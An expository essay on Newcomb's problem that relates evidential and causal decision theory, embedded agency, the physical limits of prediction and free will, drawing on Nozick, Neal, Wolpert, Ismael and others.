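# Embedded Agency and Newcomb's Problem: Can an Agent Be a Predictable Part of the World It Acts In?

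## What is Newcomb's problem, and what is an embedded agent?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Someone forecasts whether a person will take one box or two, and uses the forecast to decide whether to put money in one of the boxes. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about what the person should do.

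An embedded agent is a physical part of the world it thinks about and acts on, as every human being is. The term comes from AI research, but the idea bears directly on Newcomb's problem, because a forecaster who can examine a person and work out what she will choose is treating her as part of the world.

### The two boxes

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone, which is called one-boxing, or take both, which is called two-boxing, and she keeps whatever she finds. Before she chooses, a Predictor forecasts her choice. If the Predictor expects her to one-box, it puts the million in the opaque box. If it expects her to two-box, it leaves that box empty. She knows all this, and she has good evidence that the Predictor is usually right. The possible results are these:

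| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick returned to the problem in 1974 and 1993, as Schmidtz and Wright recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). The 1974 version appeared in *Scientific American*, in Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. There Nozick suggested imagining the Predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of human psychology. He also closed a loophole by specifying that the Predictor puts nothing in the opaque box if it expects someone to leave the choice to chance, such as by tossing a coin.

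Nozick excluded any influence backwards in time, so nothing the person does now can alter the forecast. The statistician Radford Neal adds several conditions in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look directly into the future. The person has plenty of time to think after the Predictor has filled the boxes, because thinking she did earlier might have influenced the forecast. She plays only once and cares only about the money. Nothing she knows about herself gives her reason to think the Predictor is more or less accurate for her than for other people.

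The requirement about self-knowledge is easy to break. Neal discusses a game-show story in which the forecaster asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out, before she decides, that her opaque box is empty. Most people on either side of the debate would tell her to take both boxes, so the story no longer separates the two sides.

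### Two ways of valuing the choice

The argument for one-boxing is that the person's choice is evidence of what the Predictor foresaw. The Predictor has almost certainly foreseen her choice correctly, so she will almost certainly get $1,000 if she takes both boxes and a million if she takes only the opaque box.

Evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, turns this into a calculation. It weights each outcome by its probability *given that the person performs the act*. Let R be the Predictor's accuracy, the same for people who one-box and people who two-box. Then the values, in dollars, are:

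V(one-box) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0

V(two-box) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. If it is right with probability R, the expected values in dollars are R × 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected value when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, or when R is above 0.5005.

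That is barely better than tossing a coin, because the million is a thousand times the sure sum. If the larger prize were only ten times the smaller, R would have to exceed 0.55. This calculation assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to the person as the one before. Nozick noticed that many readers assumed this without comment.

The case for two-boxing rests on what the person's choice can cause. By the time she chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Either way, she is $1,000 better off taking both. Decision theorists say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing because it does better in every possible state of the world.

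Causal decision theory (CDT), the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, reaches the same verdict by a calculation of its own. Since the choice has no effect on the forecast, CDT uses a single probability for each forecast, whichever act is under consideration. Call the probability that the Predictor forecast one-boxing q. Then:

U(one-box) = q × 1,000,000 + (1 − q) × 0

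U(two-box) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000

The second line is 1,000 more than the first whatever q is, so the difference doesn't depend on the Predictor's accuracy. A two-boxer can agree that the Predictor is right 99 times in 100, expect to get $1,000, and still think that leaving the transparent box behind would have gained her nothing.

CDT has several general versions. Robert Stalnaker proposed one in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the history from there. Where EDT uses the probability of a state given an act, Stalnaker used the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that state would obtain". Because the act does not cause the forecast, "if I took one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing" is exactly as probable as "the forecast was one-boxing", and so is "if I took both boxes,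 the forecast would have been one-boxing".

Lewis's 1981 version doesn't use such conditionals. In it, K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does, and the expected utility of an act A is the sum, over every such K, of P(K) × U(K and A). In Newcomb's problem, the two accounts that matter are that the million is in the box whatever she does and that it is absent whatever she does.

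### When is dominance safe?

Arguments from dominance can go badly wrong. Suppose a student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she shouldn't study. She is ignoring the fact that studying makes passing more likely. One natural fix is to allow dominance arguments only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. That would rule out the dominance argument for two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, since the million is far more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing.

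Nozick had formulated this rule in his original essay and then rejected it because of the following case, which he repeated in Gardner's column. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and any child of S will die of it too. T did not carry the gene for the disease. The gene also tends to make people scholarly. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer the academic life, however long he lives. He reasons that choosing graduate school would be a sign that S was his father, so he takes up baseball to avoid the disease.

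Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was, but it can't change who his father was, so he has given up the career he wanted for nothing. Nozick concluded that the force of a dominance argument depends on whether the acts *influence* the states, and that a correlation between them is not enough to defeat it.

Nozick did not think this settled the question. An easy case cannot by itself decide a hard one, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers a parallel case must therefore explain why the original seemed less clear. Nozick applied this requirement to one-boxers too, some of whom had written that the problem was equivalent to one in which the person chooses first and openly.

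The gene in Nozick's story is a *common cause*, an earlier state that influences two later events and so makes them correlated, although neither causes the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a standard example, a barometer that falls before a storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, and someone who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the chance of a storm from the barometer.

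In Newcomb's problem, the obvious candidate for a common cause is the person's own disposition. A *disposition* is a standing property that shows itself under particular conditions, as a glass is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis in the same encyclopedia's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. This analysis has well-known counterexamples, such as a fragile glass in thick packing, which would survive the blow, but it is close enough for the present purpose. If a person has a settled disposition to one-box when the Predictor examines her, that disposition leads the Predictor to put in the million and later leads her to leave the $1,000 behind.

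According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists can agree that a rational person who expects to meet the Predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while still insisting that the act of one-boxing is irrational once the money is in place.

Readers of *Scientific American* leaned the other way. Of the first 148 who wrote in to try to resolve the problem, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four said the Predictor could not exist. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39.0% favored taking both boxes and 31.2% favored taking only the opaque one.

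Writers disagree about how accurate the Predictor must be for the problem to pose a real dilemma. Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal, who is a two-boxer in realistic cases of this kind, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave, and points out that several recent writers accept 90%. The arithmetic gives Neal some support, since anyone who one-boxes because of the EDT calculation should also do so at 0.6, where one-boxing has an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000.

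### Alexei and Emmy

Both calculations begin with a table with the agent's acts down one side and the states of the world along the top. Readers naturally picture the agent standing apart from the world and picking a row. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by the researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, uses two characters to contrast that picture with a more realistic one.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. He chooses by comparing the results of all the inputs he could give and picking the best.

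Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is not given a function from actions to results. Her action is itself a fact about the environment, and she will take only one, so it is unclear what it means to say that she chose a better action than the others. Her environment is larger than she is, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head. She also cannot treat herself as an unchanging atom, because she is made of the same materials as her surroundings and those materials can change.

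Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Embedded agents, like Emmy, differ in four ways:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- their parts are similar to the parts of the environment.

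An agent can be forecast because it is made of the same kind of parts as its environment. A brain is a physical object, and Nozick's visitor from another planet can measure it like any other. An environment much larger than the agent also has room for a copy of the agent, or for a good model of it. Demski and Garrabrant note that such copies can destroy any clean boundary between the agent's outputs and everything else. Alexei's decisions enter the game only through the controller, whereas Emmy's way of deciding may already have influenced a forecast before she acts.

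Emmy's ability to reason about herself affects what she can know about her own choice while she is still making it, but not whether someone else can predict what she will do.

Nothing so far favours taking one box or two. Demski and Garrabrant list Newcomb's problem as contentious, along with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. They ask whether one of two robots with the same program and the same history should act as though it controlled both. They answer that it depends on where you draw the boundary around "yourself". Two people could agree on every physical fact about Emmy and the Predictor and still draw that boundary differently.

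The Predictor in Neal's version is embedded too, so it has to work from what it can observe, with whatever computing power fits inside the world. Whether it can predict a person's choices is a separate question from whether *determinism* is true. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that a deterministic world may be impossible to predict from within, and that parts of a non-deterministic world may be highly predictable. Newcomb's problem requires only that the person's choices be predictable enough.

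Some of Nozick's correspondents objected that a person whose choice is almost certainly predictable is not really choosing. Nozick found this objection hard to press, since choices are what the Predictor appears to predict. Whether it succeeds depends largely on *compatibilism*, which the same encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. A compatibilist can hold that a choice is free even if it has a long chain of causes, some of them visible to a Predictor.

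Some one-boxers argue that people who take both boxes reason like Alexei when they are in Emmy's position, forgetting that they, their choice and the forecast are all parts of one causal system. The question is whether two-boxers do forget this, and whether remembering it would give them a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

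## Can something inside the world forecast what an agent will do?

A forecaster can know all the relevant facts about an agent and still be wrong if the agent hears the forecast and does the opposite. Suppose Emmy takes both boxes if the forecaster announces that she will one-box, and one-boxes if the forecaster announces that she will take both, so that either announcement is false. This requires neither free will nor chance, since a very simple machine can do the same in a world where every event follows from earlier ones.

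In Newcomb's problem, the Predictor never tells the person its forecast, so she cannot set out to contradict it. Several well-known arguments about the limits of prediction therefore do not apply, because they depend on the agent learning the forecast. Whether anyone could forecast well enough in practice is a separate question.

### Forecasts that the agent hears

A forecaster who faces a contrarian may do better by announcing a probability instead of a plain yes or no. Let p be the announced chance that Emmy will one-box, and let f(p) be the chance that she really does so after hearing p. The announcement is accurate only if

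f(p) = p

Mathematicians call such a value of p a *fixed point* of f.

Suppose Emmy tends to do the opposite of any forecast she hears, so that f(p) = 1 − p. If she is told that she has a 90% chance of one-boxing, she one-boxes 10% of the time. Setting 1 − p equal to p gives p = 1/2, so 50% is the only accurate announcement. That is little help to a Predictor deciding whether to put money in a box. If Emmy one-boxes half the time, the Predictor will be right half the time, just short of the accuracy of 0.5005 above which EDT recommends one-boxing.

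A stricter contrarian has no fixed point at all. Any announced probability below 1/2 makes her certain to one-box, so f(p) = 1, and any other makes her certain not to, so f(p) = 0. This leaves no fixed point only because f jumps at 1/2. If f is continuous, its graph starts on or above the line f(p) = p when p = 0 and ends on or below it when p = 1, so it must meet the line somewhere. An accurate public forecast therefore exists for every agent whose probability of one-boxing varies continuously with the forecast she hears.

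A hidden forecast is even easier to get right. If Emmy never learns p, her chance of one-boxing doesn't depend on it. Call that chance a. The forecast p = a is then accurate. The forecaster still has to find out what a is, but Emmy can no longer make every forecast wrong.

If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, the agent can see what the Predictor forecast before she chooses. Neal points out that the Predictor cannot be right about an agent who takes only the second box when she sees that it is empty and takes both when she sees that it holds the million. If she does the reverse, the Predictor is right whatever it forecasts.

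### From Popper to Ismael

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) traces the debate back to Karl Popper. In 1950 Popper argued that a predictor inside the world can't fully predict its own future, partly because it can't hold a complete description of itself. He also used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that one could build a computer to answer such questions with an error message, and this response would be perfectly predictable. Popper's arguments are also about predicting oneself, whereas Newcomb's Predictor forecasts someone else.

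From 1960 onwards, Donald MacKay used the puzzle to argue for free will. He counted a forecast of a person's choice as true only if it would stay true when she heard and believed it. By this standard, her choice was "logically indeterminate" until she made it, even in a deterministic world. Rummens and Cuypers find this notion of truth implausible, because a future event can depend on whether someone announces it beforehand. For example, a forecast in a sealed envelope can be true even if reading it aloud would have made it false.

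Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) extended the problem to hidden forecasts. Scriven imagined an agent who wants to avoid being predicted and has the same information and powers of calculation as the forecaster. She doesn't need to hear the forecast, because she can work it out herself and do the opposite.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven's argument assumes, without saying so, that the agent and the forecaster can both have enough computing power to finish their calculations. The more either one calculates, the more the other must calculate to keep up. Without that assumption, the forecaster's failure may show only that it needed a faster computer.

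Newcomb's problem excludes Scriven's agent in any case. A person who could reproduce the Predictor's reasoning would know what was in the opaque box before she chose, and nearly everyone would then tell her to take both boxes. The chooser in Newcomb's problem also has no wish to prove the Predictor wrong, because she cares only about the money.

Rummens and Cuypers restored the strong form of the paradox by fixing the time at which the forecaster must print its answer, leaving the agent time to read it and respond. Making the forecaster faster then does not help. They explain the forecaster's failure by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the starting state fixes both the printed forecast P and the action A. An observer outside the world can forecast A by writing down a third quantity, P*, which affects nothing inside, and setting it equal to A. A forecaster inside the world has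 only P, which the starting state has already fixed. To succeed, it also needs P = A, which makes three conditions on two unknowns. If the agent defies every forecast she reads, P = A becomes P = not-P, which has no solution. If she follows every forecast, it becomes P = P, and any forecast comes true.

The forecaster may even be able to work out what the agent will do, yet be unable to print the right answer. Suppose the options are 0 and 1, and the forecaster prints 0 whenever it can find no consistent answer. It can work out that it will print 0 and that the agent will therefore choose 1. But if it printed 1 instead, the agent would choose 0.

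Most forecasts succeed because making them hardly affects the thing forecast. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of Jupiter, whose orbit does not noticeably change when an astronomer calculates it. They add that the forecaster and the thing forecast are never completely separate, since gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range. But the lid of the opaque box only has to keep the person from learning the forecast, and need not block every physical influence.

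Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It flashes red when someone enters the prediction "green", and green when someone enters "red". Newton's laws allow this *counterpredictive device*. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position and motion of every particle and could calculate the whole future. Ismael asks what would happen if that intellect had to enter its prediction into the device.

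Ismael argues that no intellect inside the world could know enough to forecast everything. However many past events it has recorded, Newton's equations allow for something else that would change the outcome, so it would also need to know that its record was complete. This gap is easier to see in relativity. Light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so nobody on Earth can know about a flare that began four minutes ago, though it may affect what happens here in four minutes' time. Ismael also argues that a prediction can interfere with the event and make itself wrong when every route from the past to the event runs through the prediction. She notes that this hardly matters for tides but matters a great deal for elections and stock markets, where people respond to published forecasts.

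Neither point prevents a useful forecast of whether someone will take one box. The Predictor does not need to know the state of the universe, and an unexpected event such as a solar flare will seldom change the person's choice. Syrakos (2024) goes further in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, arguing that the paradox shows only that you can't predict something while helping to bring about the opposite, not that a deterministic universe is unpredictable.

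### Wolpert's theorem

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) states the limit in a general mathematical form that covers observation and memory as well as prediction. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on U, a setup function X and a conclusion function Y. For each history u, X(u) is the device's configuration, including the question it is to answer, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no.

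The device *infers* a quantity Γ if, for every value Γ can take, there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does Γ have this value?" The answer must be correct in every history in which the device has that setup.

No device can infer everything, because no device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup that guaranteed a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?" Answering yes is wrong because the device did not answer no, and answering no is wrong because it did. Unlimited time and computing power would not help, nor would programming the device with the right answer.

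Wolpert's theorem about pairs of devices bears more directly on Newcomb's problem. Two devices are *distinguishable* if every setup of the first can occur together with every setup of the second. The theorem says that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. Suppose they could. Then some setup of the first would guarantee that its answer matched the second's, and some setup of the second would guarantee that its answer was the opposite of the first's. Since the devices are distinguishable, both setups occur together in some history, where the two answers would have to be both the same and opposite.

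If the Predictor and the person are distinguishable devices, they cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other. Newcomb's problem requires prediction in only one direction, since the Predictor forecasts the person's choice and she does not know the forecast.

Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, including whether a given person will one-box, some device infers it. This result is remote from practice, because any suitable pair of functions counts as a device and the proof does not show how to build one. The limits are also remote from practice, because they concern guaranteed answers, and a Predictor that is right 70% of the time does not guarantee its answers. Wolpert remarks that the limits are unavoidable but often irrelevant, since people usually want answers to only some of the possible questions. The later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization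 of knowledge* (2017) stresses that such results follow from the definition of a device alone, whatever the laws of physics.

### Is a brain too complicated to forecast?

Another argument against the Predictor starts from computation. Stephen Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, a procedure for colouring rows of cells black or white. Each new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the middle or right-hand cell of these three is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour to the left-hand one. Otherwise it takes the same colour as the left-hand one. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a central column that looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the central cell in row 1,000 is to work out the 999 rows above it.

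Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome by a method substantially shorter than running it. He argues that many natural processes are irreducible. If human deliberation is one of them, the objection goes, the only way to learn what a person will choose is to let her choose.

The conclusion does not follow, because irreducibility rules out skipping steps but not running them faster. A computer ten times as fast as another will reach row 1,000 of Rule 30 in a tenth of the time, so its owner can announce the colour of the cell before the slower machine gets there. In the same way, a Predictor with an accurate enough copy of a person's starting state and a faster way of running it could finish before the person does. Irreducibility would be a serious obstacle to a forecaster that had to simulate the whole world, including itself, because it would have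 no spare speed or space, but one person is only a small part of the world.

Getting the copy is harder. Rummens and Cuypers mention that a starting state is difficult to measure precisely, and in some systems a tiny error soon grows large. But a forecaster who wants a single yes-or-no answer may not need an exact simulation. Even Rule 30 produces regular stripes near its left-hand edge, which anyone can extend without computing the middle. Similarly, it is easy to forecast the choice of someone who has published defences of two-boxing for twenty years without simulating her brain.

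### Forecasting from categories of people

Neal's August 2026 analysis describes a Predictor of this modest sort. It sorts people into categories, finds how often people in each category one-box, and uses that rate to forecast each person's choice, so it needs no theory of the brain. One category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Four such yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories. The attributes don't have to cause the choice; height, for example, may help only because it is correlated with sex.

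The Predictor first needs to know w, the share of the population in each category, and q, the fraction of each category that one-boxes. It can get w by counting, but asking people what they would do is not good enough for finding q, because people often behave differently when the money is real. Neal's Predictor instead deceives a large sample of people into thinking that they face a Predictor with an established accuracy R, perhaps by bribing others to pose as satisfied past participants, and watches what they do. If their choices are too irregular for accuracy R, it tries a new sample with a lower figure, until it finds a value of R that it can truthfully claim.

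The Predictor should be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, and simply forecasting the majority choice in each category will rarely achieve that. So it forecasts one-boxing at random, with a chance p chosen for each category. Its accuracy for each group, adding over all the categories, is:

accuracy for one-boxers = sum of (p × q × w) ÷ sum of (q × w)

accuracy for two-boxers = sum of ((1 − p) × (1 − q) × w) ÷ sum of ((1 − q) × w)

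Take a population in which 80% of people belong to a category where 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category where 55% do. One-boxers make up 15% of the whole: 4% from the larger category and 11% from the smaller. If the Predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it also forecasts one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the larger category, both figures become 77.0%. Neal works through two more populations:

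| Share of population in each category | Fraction who one-box | Chance of a one-boxing forecast | Best equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 5%, 55% | 13.9%, 100% | 0.770 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 80%, 10%, 70% | 100%, 0%, 63.3% | 0.707 |
| 10%, 90% | 40%, 0% | 94.1%, 0% | 0.941 |

In the last row, the Predictor nearly always forecasts one-boxing for people in the first category, although 60% of them take both boxes. It still forecasts 94.1% of one-boxers and 94.1% of two-boxers correctly, because almost everyone outside that category takes both. Yet most of the people who find the million are two-boxers, so most of the Predictor's one-boxing forecasts are wrong, even though it is right about 94% of one-boxers.

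Neal invented these populations to show how the method works, so the accuracies are only illustrations. A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky provides a little real evidence. They told 40 people that a program had analysed their earlier answers to questions about prisoner's dilemmas and predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem. No such program existed, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people. The stakes were also only around a dollar, but the result still makes an accuracy above 0.5005 easy to believe.

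More attributes could improve the forecasts, but counting the one-boxers in each category soon becomes impractical, since twenty yes-or-no attributes give over a million categories. Neal suggests using a statistical model to estimate each person's chance of one-boxing, grouping people with similar estimates, and then measuring how often each group one-boxes in a fresh sample.

### What the participant may know

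An accurate Predictor isn't enough for Newcomb's problem. The participant must also be able to apply the accuracy figure to herself. Write B for everything she knows, including how her deliberation is going. Neal's condition about self-knowledge is then:

P(forecast correct | she one-boxes, B) = P(forecast correct | she two-boxes, B) = R

The condition fails if she knows too much about the Predictor's method. If she knows her own category and the chance p that the Predictor forecasts one-boxing for people in it, her probability that the million is there is p whichever way she chooses. Her choice then gives her no evidence about whether the million is there. The philosophy student in the game-show story was nearly in this position.

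The condition holds exactly if she does not know her category and her only evidence about it is the population shares. It holds even if she also knows each category's one-boxing rate and its chance of a one-boxing forecast. She could plausibly be this ignorant if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants, but not if they depend on age.

The intermediate case is a participant who knows her category and its size but has no idea how people in it tend to choose. Neal calculates what she should believe when there are two categories, the Predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7 and, before learning that figure, she considered every one-boxing rate equally likely. To within rounding, the answer is the same whether she takes one box or two:

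| Sizes of the two categories | Her estimate of the accuracy if she is in the larger | If she is in the smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 60%, 40% | 0.727 | 0.660 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.717 | 0.631 |
| 95%, 5% | 0.704 | 0.620 |

Private knowledge can have a larger effect. Suppose the Predictor's two categories are equal in size, but the participant knows she has another trait that the Predictor can't see and only 20% of people share. Her estimate falls to about 0.56. Neal considers private knowledge the biggest threat to the condition, because a real person knows a vast amount about herself. While deliberating, she may think of a clever and unusual argument for two-boxing and doubt that the Predictor allowed for it. The Predictor can reduce this risk by using narrow categories and keeping them secret.

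The condition is stricter than the dispute between EDT and CDT requires. With Newcomb's payoffs, EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the million is more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing by more than 0.001. In one of Neal's most lopsided examples, the participant should think the Predictor is 76.9% likely to be right if she one-boxes and only 28.7% likely if she two-boxes. The probability of the million is then 0.769 given one-boxing and 0.713 given two-boxing. That difference of 0.056 is well above 0.001, so EDT and CDT still disagree even though the condition is far from being met.

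In Neal's *impersonal* Newcomb problem, the Predictor makes the same forecast for everybody, based on what most people in the population do. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice it favours. If a participant considers both possibilities equally likely and herself typical, then on one-boxing she should put the chance that one-boxers are the majority at (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), which is 0.8. Her choice is therefore good evidence about the contents of the box, although the Predictor has never examined her.

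The condition also fails if participants can choose at random. Suppose half of them decide to one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the Predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. It forecasts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the Predictor forecast one-boxing. Her probability that the forecast was right is then 1 if her random device selects one-boxing and 0 if it selects two-boxing, rather than 0.8 in both cases. Worse, she knows that the million is there, so EDT would recommend ignoring the device and taking both boxes.

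Nozick blocked this by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal thinks this rule is unmotivated, and compares it to withholding the million from anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating. A weaker alternative requires only that the participant's overall probability that the forecast is correct be R before she sees what her random device tells her to do. The example meets this condition because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Neal adds that the standard problem gives people little reason to randomise, since the usual arguments favour either one box or two.

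### Could it really happen?

Several philosophers have doubted that Newcomb's problem could arise. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1977 that "no conceivable kind of situation" fits everything people naturally take the problem to involve. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, wrote in 2014 that the version with a 90% accurate Predictor is science fiction that "never has faced and never will face any real person". José Luis Bermúdez, who rejected every supposed real-life example he examined, challenged others in 2018 to provide a fully described case with a convincing explanation of how a rational person could come to have the probabilities the problem requires.

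Neal replies with the category-based Predictor. It relies on the fact that groups of people differ on average in almost everything they do, and it needs no technology beyond today's. Neal agrees that practical, ethical and financial obstacles make it unlikely that anyone will ever stage the game. But these obstacles are ordinary, and if people can imagine a case in ordinary terms, they can ask what a rational person should do in it.

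This answers Bermúdez well, since Neal supplies both the mechanism and the participant's probabilities, but it only partly answers Ahmed. The 0.941 in the table shows that categories can yield an accuracy above 90%, but only in an invented population where 96% of people take both boxes. Mackie had a highly accurate Predictor in mind, and Neal largely concedes the point, holding that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts, which is beyond present technology. A one-boxer whose intuition depends on a Predictor that almost never fails could therefore say that Neal has realised a different and less persuasive problem.

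### Two games or one?

Wolpert also questioned, with the physicist Gregory Benford, whether the problem is well defined. Benford had worked with Newcomb, who said he would take just the opaque box, asking "why fight a God-like being?" In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing two different games without realising it.

They call the one-boxer Fearful and the two-boxer Realist. In Fearful's game, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast given each choice, and therefore its own accuracy, while the person sets the probability of each choice. In Realist's game, the Predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the person sets the probability of each choice given each forecast. Since she can't see the forecast, those probabilities must be the same whatever the forecast was. One-boxing is best in Fearful's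 game, and two-boxing is best in Realist's.

Wolpert and Benford prove that the two games can't both be going on. Suppose the Predictor is 90% accurate and a person one-boxes in half of 100 plays. The Predictor forecasts one-boxing in 50 plays, and she one-boxes in 45 of them and takes both boxes in five. It forecasts two-boxing in the other 50, and she takes both boxes in 45 of them and one-boxes in five. Realist's game requires her choice to be statistically independent of the forecast, but she one-boxes in 90% of the plays with a one-boxing forecast and in only 10% of the rest. The same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, unless she always makes the same choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question has a definite answer only after someone specifies which game is being played.

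Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of the problem, the Predictor's skill. If the forecast is statistically independent of the choice, the Predictor has no skill. Two-boxers accept that the forecast and the choice are correlated and deny only that the choice affects the forecast.

The objection succeeds against Wolpert and Benford's account of two-boxing. Their proof is sound, but it rules out only statistical independence, and two-boxers rely on causal independence. Wolpert and Benford consider it an advantage that their analysis needs no notion of causation and would be the same if the Predictor filled the box after watching the person choose. But that change is decisive for two-boxers, because taking only the opaque box would then cause the million to be there, and CDT would recommend one-boxing as firmly as EDT does.

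## Can a predictable agent still be making a decision?

Some of Nozick's correspondents thought that a person is not really choosing if the Predictor has almost certainly foreseen her choice. Another worry is that, even if she is choosing, perhaps she cannot say how likely she is to one-box while she is still making up her mind. These worries are independent. A man with a compulsion may know exactly what he is about to do without being free to do anything else, and a person may choose freely with no idea beforehand what she will choose.

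### Is there any point in deliberating?

If a person's character has already fixed what she will do, asking what she should do may seem pointless. She also cannot change the forecast. According to Craig's *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (1987), Mackie thought that one-boxing would be justified if the choice caused the earlier forecast and the forecast caused the money to be there, but Nozick's rules exclude such backward causation.

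Craig also reports other writers' conclusions about free choice. Bar-Hillel and Margalit wrote that such a Predictor would show free choice to be an illusion, though people would have to go on behaving as if it existed. Don Locke argued that nobody can change an infallible Predictor's forecast once it has been made, so the person cannot choose anything else. Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes to show his support for free will, even though it would almost certainly cost him a million dollars.

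Locke's argument applies only to a Predictor that cannot be wrong, not to one that is right 77% of the time. Even an infallible Predictor guarantees only that the forecast and the choice match. They match because the Predictor has examined whatever will lead the person to choose as she does, including how she weighs reasons.

Recent online discussions have revived the objection for a perfect Predictor with an analogy. Suppose you write a program to play the game for you, and a programmer reads it and fills the opaque box accordingly. Even a committed two-boxer would submit a program that one-boxes, and nobody would ask what the program ought to do once it was running. On this view, a person the Predictor has scanned is like the running program. She made her real decision before the scan, when she last thought about such problems, and now she is only carrying it out.

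The comparison works less well for a program that has to work out its answer. A chess program with no random element is predictable, since anyone with a copy and a faster computer can find its next move in advance. Yet the program plays that move because it has compared it with the others, and one move may still be better than another. If its owner removed the comparison, reasoning that the result was fixed anyway, the program would play worse. Similarly, earlier causes can determine how a person deliberates, and her deliberation can still determine what she does. Deliberation makes no difference only when a person's character produces the act whatever she concludes, as with someone who has an uncontrollable urge to grab both boxes.

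Peter van Inwagen and others have argued that anyone who deliberates must believe in *libertarian* freedom, which requires that earlier causes not determine our choices. A determinist who deliberates would then be contradicting herself. Levy's *Determinist deliberations* (2006) reports that compatibilists have replied by proposing other accounts of the freedom that deliberation presupposes. On one such account, she need only believe that whatever she decides to do, her decision will make her do it. She can believe this while also believing that her decision has causes.

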